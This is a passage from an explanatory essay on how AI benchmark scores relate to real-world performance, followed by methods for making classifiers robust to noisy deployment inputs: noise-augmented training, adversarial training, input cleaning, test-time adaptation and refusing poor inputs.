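The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark and The Decoder both give 16.1% for the same model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

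Better models may explain only part of the increase, because the July update also used stronger scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The increase is still progress for someone who wants a finished project, but the change in scaffolding makes the models' own contribution harder to measure.

The index is still a proxy. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed it alongside two similar benchmarks, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect AI to become more useful as scores on all three rise. But they argue that even high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelance designer, for instance, may also have to work out what a client wants and adapt when the client changes their mind.

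Benchmarks also cover some kinds of work much better than others. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched the tasks in 43 agent benchmarks with US occupations. Most benchmarking effort went into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Management made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. A high average over many benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of how well an agent would do jobs outside software.

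### Levels of performance and rates of progress

One reading of these results is that proxy benchmarks give a misleading picture of how well a system will do in use. The medical study is the clearest case, because people using models that named a relevant condition about 95% of the time did no better than people without them. The maintainers' reviews also support this reading, though the gap was smaller and might shrink further if the models could revise their work.

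*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which systems with good test results were of limited use or caused harm. In one, a system for predicting sepsis in hospital patients missed 67% of cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients, despite strong results in its developer's own tests. Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that evaluations should measure whether people become better at reaching their goals. Because the paper collects failures, it can show that the problem occurs in many fields, but not how often good benchmark results lead to useful systems.

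Benchmarks may still track progress even when they overstate how well models perform in messier work. In Kwa and colleagues' data, success rates rose by similar amounts on messier and cleaner tasks. Maintainers also accepted more changes from newer models. The Remote Labor Index adds evidence that models have also improved on complete projects judged by people. The medical study provides no evidence either way, because it compared three models from the same period.

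Even if both readings are right, a benchmark score alone is not enough to forecast results in use. Suppose the average automated score in METR's study rose from 58% to 80%. The adjusted acceptance rate would reach 56% if it stayed 24 points lower, but only about 46% if it remained the same fraction of the automated score. METR's data are too imprecise to show which forecast is more likely.

The medical study, the messiness ratings and the maintainers' reviews all used models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures do not show how large the gaps are for current models. Such figures can go out of date quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent fell short of the professional standard on 97.5% of projects in October 2025 and 84.2% in July 2026. In Anthropic's November results, the figure was 58.7%.

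## Ways to reduce the loss

Developers can train on degraded inputs, clean inputs before classification, adapt the model during use, or have it reject poor inputs. The first three mainly reduce the loss caused by differences between the training data and the data the model receives in use. Rejecting inputs can also avoid errors caused by missing information, but someone else then has to handle the rejected cases. Correcting wrong training labels, described earlier, addresses a separate source of error.

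### Training on degraded inputs

The most direct fix is to corrupt some of the training inputs with the kind of noise expected in deployment, so that the model learns a decision rule suited to noisy data. The corrupted inputs keep their original labels, so no new labeling is needed, but developers have to know roughly what the noise will look like.

Adding a little random noise also has a more general effect. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that it acts as a penalty on functions that change steeply. Suppose a network gives the output y(x), t is the correct output, and training minimises half the average of (y − t)². Now add noise ξ with mean 0 and variance η² to the input:

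1. For small ξ, the output changes by about ξ times the slope of y at x.
2. Positive and negative values of ξ cancel out on average, but their squares do not. They add η² times the squared slope to the average of (y − t)².
3. Another term of the same size depends on the curvature of y. Bishop shows that it vanishes at the minimum, because the network's output there is already close to the average correct answer.

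With several inputs xᵢ, the result is

loss with noise ≈ clean loss + (η²/2) × average of Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)²

The approximation holds only for small noise, unless y is linear, in which case it is exact at any noise level. In the earlier two-feature example, least-squares training on clean data gives x₁ a weight w₁ of 0.76 and x₂ a weight of 0.19. Adding noise of standard deviation 2 to x₁ during training adds a penalty of 2w₁² to the loss. With w₁ at 0.76, the penalty would be 1.16, compared with a clean loss of 0.02. Training with this noise therefore lowers the weight on x₁ to 0.05 and raises the weight on x₂ to 0.76, and the error on noisy inputs falls from 26.8% to 2.0%.

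Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, damaging between 0% and 100% of the training images and training ten networks for each setting. When salt-and-pepper noise replaced a fifth of the pixels in every test image, a network trained on clean images was about 25% accurate. Adding noise to 10 to 20% of the training images raised accuracy to about 91%, while accuracy on clean images stayed above 90%. Almost all of the drop was therefore mismatch loss. For strong blur, the same approach raised accuracy from about 20% to over 80%.

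The test images had the same kind and strength of damage as the noisy training images, so these figures are close to a best case. They don't measure how well the networks would handle kinds of damage missing from training.

### Too much noise and too little

Sun and Wang (2023), in *Neural Network Analytic Continuation for Monte Carlo*, measured what happens when the noise level in training is wrong. Their networks reconstruct a physical spectrum from noisy simulation results, which isn't classification, but the experiment changes only the noise level. The table gives the error of the reconstructed spectrum, where 0 is perfect:

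| Noise in test data | Training noise 0.0001 | Training noise 0.001 | Training noise 0.003 | Training noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 0.003 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 0.310 | 0.148 | 0.060 | 0.035 |

The error is lowest in every row when the training and test noise levels match. Training with 100 times too much noise doubles the error, but training with 100 times too little multiplies it by nine. Sun and Wang explain that a very noisy training set still contains some examples with little noise, while a nearly clean one contains no very noisy examples.

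The two-feature example shows another reason to prefer too much training noise to too little. A rule trained with too little noise relies on x₁ and loses 24.8 percentage points of accuracy on noisy inputs, where x₁ fails. A rule trained with too much noise gives almost no weight to x₁ but can still use x₂, and it loses 1.7 points on clean inputs. Too much noise can still be the worse mistake if nearly all the deployment inputs are clean, or if no other feature is less affected by noise.

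Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, also found that the best noise level for training was close to the level in the test data. They replaced random pixels in pictures of handwritten digits. Replacing about 65% of the training pixels gave the highest accuracy averaged over all test levels from 0% to 100%. That figure suits the few developers who would consider every noise level equally likely.

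A common compromise is to train on a mix of noise levels. Neumann and Vu (2021), in *Investigations on Audiovisual Emotion Recognition in Noisy Conditions*, trained networks to recognise emotions in speech, with added noise at −10 to 5 dB. Networks trained only on clean speech did much worse in noise. Those trained and tested at the same noise level lost far less accuracy. Training on all levels together also greatly improved accuracy on noisy speech, though it sometimes lowered accuracy on clean speech. Neumann and Vu point out that people speak differently in noisy places, and adding noise to a quiet recording can't imitate this.

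### Adversarial training on bird sounds

Adversarial training searches for the small input changes that would harm a classifier most, which random noise seldom contains. Each training step calculates which small change would increase the training loss most, then trains the model to give a similar answer with and without it. If every input value may change by at most ε, the output y of a smooth function can change by up to about ε × Σᵢ |∂y/∂xᵢ|, so this method also favours functions that change less steeply.

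*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* trained models adversarially on BirdSet's focal recordings and tested them on unaltered soundscapes. It measured mean average precision, which is high when the clips that contain a species rank above those that don't. With the better of two versions of the method, the average over seven test sets rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for a related model.

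The gain varied across test sets. ConvNeXt's score rose from 0.25 to 0.31 on the noisy recordings from Peru, but only from 0.68 to 0.69 on NBP. The paper attributes the small gain on NBP to the high starting score, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the score on the Hawaiian set started at 0.24 and fell slightly. Gains tended to be larger where the test sounds differed more from the training sounds, but with seven test sets and a rank correlation of 0.43, this is weak evidence.

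The method needs extra computing but no knowledge of the deployment noise. Without that knowledge, however, the changes it trains against may have little in common with the effects of wind or distance.

### Copying a platform's compression

When a known system causes the damage, developers can measure that system. Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, did this for videos on social media, where platforms limit how many files a researcher can upload. Their method has four steps:

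1. Upload a small set of videos to the platform and download the results.
2. Compress each original by increasing amounts, at the platform's resolution, until it uses no more data per second than the downloaded version.
3. Average the settings found for each resolution.
4. Use those settings to compress a whole training set without uploading it.

Montibeller and colleagues tested four networks on five kinds of face manipulation. Detectors trained only on original videos missed many more fakes after the videos had been uploaded to Facebook or YouTube. Further training on videos that imitated uploaded ones helped about as much as further training on real uploads. One exception was a manipulation called NeuralTextures on YouTube, where training on the imitations led to fewer detected fakes but also fewer false alarms. The researchers suspect that the fixed threshold of 0.5 was unsuitable there.

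The settings became stable with about 30 videos per resolution. In a second test, with uploads from 2025, the results for Facebook and YouTube were less consistent, probably because upload limits left at most 26 videos per resolution. A platform can also change its compression at any time, so developers would have to repeat the measurement.

This repair removes only the mismatch that compression causes. Each detector was trained and tested on a single kind of manipulation, so the results don't show how the detectors would perform on video from new generators.

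### Very heavy corruption

Networks can learn from very noisy inputs if the labels are correct. Tahmassebpur and colleagues replaced 80% of the pixels in their training images with random values, and the networks still classified about 70% or more of clean test images correctly on all three datasets they used, compared with 10% for guessing.

The networks learn only a crude rule from such images, however. As the corruption approaches 100%, a wide network chooses the class i with the highest value of

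Σₖ xₖ (average of pixel k in class i − average of pixel k in all classes)

Tahmassebpur and colleagues mathematically derived a rule that compares a picture with the average picture of each class. The rule matched their networks well when at least 90% of the pixels were random. It works for handwritten digits and clothing, whose average pictures are recognisable. It would fail for classes that have nearly the same average and differ only in fine details.

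More data helps, but at a steep price. The ratio of signal to noise in the network's output grows with

(1 − p)² × pixels per image × training images per class

where p is the share of random pixels. Going from 90% to 95% random pixels halves 1 − p, so keeping the same ratio takes four times as many images.

Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, found a sudden breakdown in another setting, classifiers that decide which of three viruses a short piece of DNA comes from. They changed a growing share of the bases (the letters of the genetic code) in the training data and tested on unchanged data. The accuracy of all four classifiers started between 74% and 86% and declined steadily until about 75% of the bases were changed. It then collapsed, and the classifiers assigned almost every piece to one virus.

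Karr and Ruane had not expected this, but it probably happens because the training data no longer contain any information about the virus. DNA has four bases, so if each base in a sequence changes with probability 75% and the three alternatives are equally likely, all four bases have a 25% chance of appearing at each position, regardless of the original.

### Cleaning the input first

Developers can also keep the classifier unchanged and first run its inputs through a program that removes noise or sharpens the picture. Turgeman and Tirer consider it obvious that this can help a fixed classifier trained on clean data if it makes the new inputs more like the training data. Such a classifier is not the best possible one for noisy data. By their theorem described earlier, the program cannot improve the best possible classifier. Its only information about a particular case is the noisy input,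 so it can't add evidence about the label.

In the two-feature example, multiplying the noisy x₁ by 0.21 gives the best linear estimate of the clean x₁ and cuts the old rule's error from 26.8% to 14.9%. Refitting the rule, which corresponds to multiplying x₁ by 0.015, cuts the error to 2.0%, so the best estimate of the clean input is not the best input for the classifier. A denoiser that wrongly removed x₂ as noise would raise the error to 31.0%, and retraining the classifier afterward could not lower it.

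Older speech recognisers often benefited from denoising. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) cites a method that cut the word error rate by more than 30% on a standard set of noisy recordings. Recognisers that have learned from large amounts of noisy speech have less mismatch to repair. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, tested four of them on 500 acted medical consultations, with and without a widely used denoiser called MetricGAN+. These are the word error rates with hospital background noise at 10 dB, and the increases with the strongest artificial hiss:

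| System | Noisy speech | After denoising | Increase with strong hiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2% | 9.2% | 14.8 points |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.3% | 12.3% | 46.6 points |
| Whisper Large v3 | 8.8% | 25.8% | 34.9 points |
| Parakeet | 10.9% | 16.8% | 11.9 points |

Denoising made the transcripts worse in all 40 combinations of system and condition. Even without added noise, it raised the error rate by 1.3 to 3.2 points. The denoiser, MetricGAN+, was trained to improve measures of how speech sounds to people, and it can remove details that a recogniser uses. The study covers only one denoiser, and Chondhekar and colleagues work for the company that makes Parrotlet-a. Still, the result agrees with the earlier test, in which speech enhancement made both Parakeet and human listeners less accurate.

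Images give a similar picture. Super-resolution lowered accuracy in the low-resolution tests described earlier. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Restore What Matters*, tried to repair videos of faces that a camera had filmed through turbulent air from far away:

| Measure | No repair | Repair every video | Skip most clear videos | Also train both programs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True matches accepted, at 0.1% false matches | 62.6% | 63.5% | 63.3% | 64.1% |
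| Right person among the top 20 | 87.2% | 86.5% | 86.9% | 87.4% |
| People missed in a search, at 1% false alarms | 51.2% | 51.6% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

Repairing every video improved the first measure and slightly worsened the other two. A repair program fills in missing detail from what it has learned about typical faces, which can make one person look more like another. Skipping repair for about 70% of the already clear videos helped overall, and so did training the repair program to improve recognition instead of appearance. The gains were small, at most 1.5 points over no repair.

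### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Test-time adaptation updates the model during use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives. It suits developers who can't predict the noise or no longer have the training data.

The simplest form uses a common part of image networks called batch normalisation. At many points in the network, it takes a feature f and computes

scale × (f − mean) / (standard deviation) + shift

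Training sets all four numbers, and the network normally keeps using them. If a camera loses contrast, the stored mean and standard deviation no longer match the inputs. Adaptation replaces them with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch.

Normalising the scores with their new mean and standard deviation restores the accuracy of the earlier fixed-threshold detector. Halving the contrast halved its average scores, from 40 to 20 for background and from 120 to 60 for objects, and raised the error from 2.3% to 48.9%. If half the images contain an object, the overall mean falls from 80 to 40 and the overall standard deviation from 44.7 to 22.4. An average object then has a normalised score of (60 − 40)/22.4 = 0.89, the same as before, and the error returns to 2.3%.

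The same calculation fails when the class mix changes. Suppose only 10% of the deployment images contain an object. The mean of the low-contrast scores is then 24 instead of 40, so the detector effectively uses a threshold of 24 and flags 34% of the empty images, for an overall error of 31%. Without adaptation it would miss nearly all objects, but its error would be only 9.8%. Adaptation would raise the error to 31% even if the contrast had never changed, because it corrects for any shift in the mean score, whether the shift comes from the class mix or the camera.

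Small batches also make the estimated mean unreliable. With four independent scores, the estimate in the half-contrast example would typically be off by about 11, and each class average is only 20 from the threshold. With a single score, the mean would equal that score, so the normalised value would always be 0. Real networks also average over positions within each image, which makes the estimates steadier, but by less than the number of positions suggests, because neighbouring positions tend to be similar.

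### Minimising entropy with Tent

Tent, a method that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021, adds a second adjustment. It uses the entropy of a prediction, which measures how undecided the model is:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the probabilities of all classes. For two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give H = 0.67, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. For each batch of test inputs, Tent works as follows:

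1. It recomputes the mean and standard deviation in each normalisation layer.
2. It calculates the model's predictions and their average entropy.
3. It changes the scale and shift in each of these layers slightly, in the direction that lowers the entropy.
4. It continues with the next batch from the changed values.

*WISE-ATTA* (2026) explains that many shifts make a model less confident without changing its most likely answer, so pushing it towards that answer tends to restore the original behaviour. When the answer is wrong, the same step makes the model more confident in its mistake. Most later methods therefore use only predictions that already have low entropy. This protects less against noise that makes a model confidently wrong, as in the one-feature example.

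A model can also reduce its entropy to 0, the minimum, by assigning every input to the same class with full confidence. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that models do collapse in this way, and that adaptation can fail to help, or do harm, when batches are small, different shifts are mixed or the stream of classes is unbalanced. Batch normalisation was a major cause of these failures. Networks that compute normalisation statistics separately for each input were more stable, but some still collapsed.

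*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse to the shift itself, which can make the features of different classes overlap. The model then predicts one class too often, and each update strengthens that tendency. The paper's remedy, which balances the influence of the predicted classes, prevented collapse in tests on medical and ordinary images. The remedy depends on a good estimate of how often the model predicts each class, which is hard to get when the true class mix is unbalanced or the batch is very small compared with the number of classes.

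Recent tests confirm that batch size matters. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compared Tent with recomputed statistics alone on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. Tent did better overall but did slightly more harm on a few mild corruptions that the original model already handled well. Tent's accuracy also didn't rise steadily with batch size, which is inconvenient because memory and speed often determine the batch size.

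*CAMA* (2026) adapts models that connect images with text and includes a correction for unreliable estimates from small batches. The correction improved accuracy by these amounts:

| Corrupted test set | Batches of 16 | Batches of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 points | 7.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.5 points | 21.0 points |
| ImageNet | 7.4 points | 11.2 points |

Other methods avoid batch statistics. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) computes a fixed reference point for each class from the original model, before any test data arrive, and compares each new input with those points. The paper also describes an older safeguard, resetting the model to its original state at regular intervals.

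Where people can label a few deployment examples, as with the probes for high-stakes conversations, adapting the model with those examples is safer than relying on unlabelled inputs alone. People can use the labels to detect a changed class mix or confident mistakes, which they can't do reliably without labels.

### Refusing poor inputs

A classifier can also decline to answer when the quality of an input is too poor. A stricter rule for refusing usually leads to fewer mistakes among the answers, but also to lower coverage, which is the share of inputs the classifier answers.

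In the one-feature example, the classifier's error on noisy inputs was 18.6%, all of it unavoidable if it had to answer every time. The least certain readings are those near 0. If the classifier answers only when x is more than a distance c from 0, the results are:

| Smallest distance c | Coverage | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 18.6% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 54% | 6.9% |
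| 1.5 | 34% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 19% | 1.9% |

To get back to its clean error of 2.3%, it would have to refuse more than three quarters of the inputs.

Choosing c requires labelled noisy data or well-calibrated probabilities. Suppose developers use the probabilities learned from clean data and let the classifier answer only when it is at least 99% confident. It then answers on 80% of clean inputs and gets 0.1% of those wrong, but on noisy inputs it answers on 73% and gets 10.9% of those wrong. The share it answers falls only slightly because the noise often makes this classifier confidently wrong.

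Another approach is to check the quality of the input. Google did this in a trial in Thailand of a system that detected diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease discussed earlier. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) covers 11 clinics where nurses photographed patients' eyes and the system graded the pictures. To reduce the risk of wrong grades, the system rejected pictures that fell below a high standard of quality.

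In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 pictures, or 21%. Many clinics had no properly darkened room, so the pictures came out worse than in the laboratory. Nurses spent time on retakes and were frustrated when the system rejected pictures they considered readable. Patients without an acceptable picture had to see a specialist, sometimes far away and on another day. Accuracy measured only on the graded pictures would not reflect these problems.

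Refusing to make a prediction from a poor input works best when a better input is easy to get. A new photograph in a darker room can contain evidence that no software could recover from the first one. A second sensor can also add evidence. In one of Neumann and Vu's datasets, the best network using sound alone had an average accuracy of 63.8% across four emotion classes on clean speech. With video added, accuracy was 71.2% on clean speech and 71.4% with babble at 5 dB, even though that network had trained only on clean sound. The video was always clear, so the benefit would probably be smaller where poor conditions affect both the camera and the microphone.
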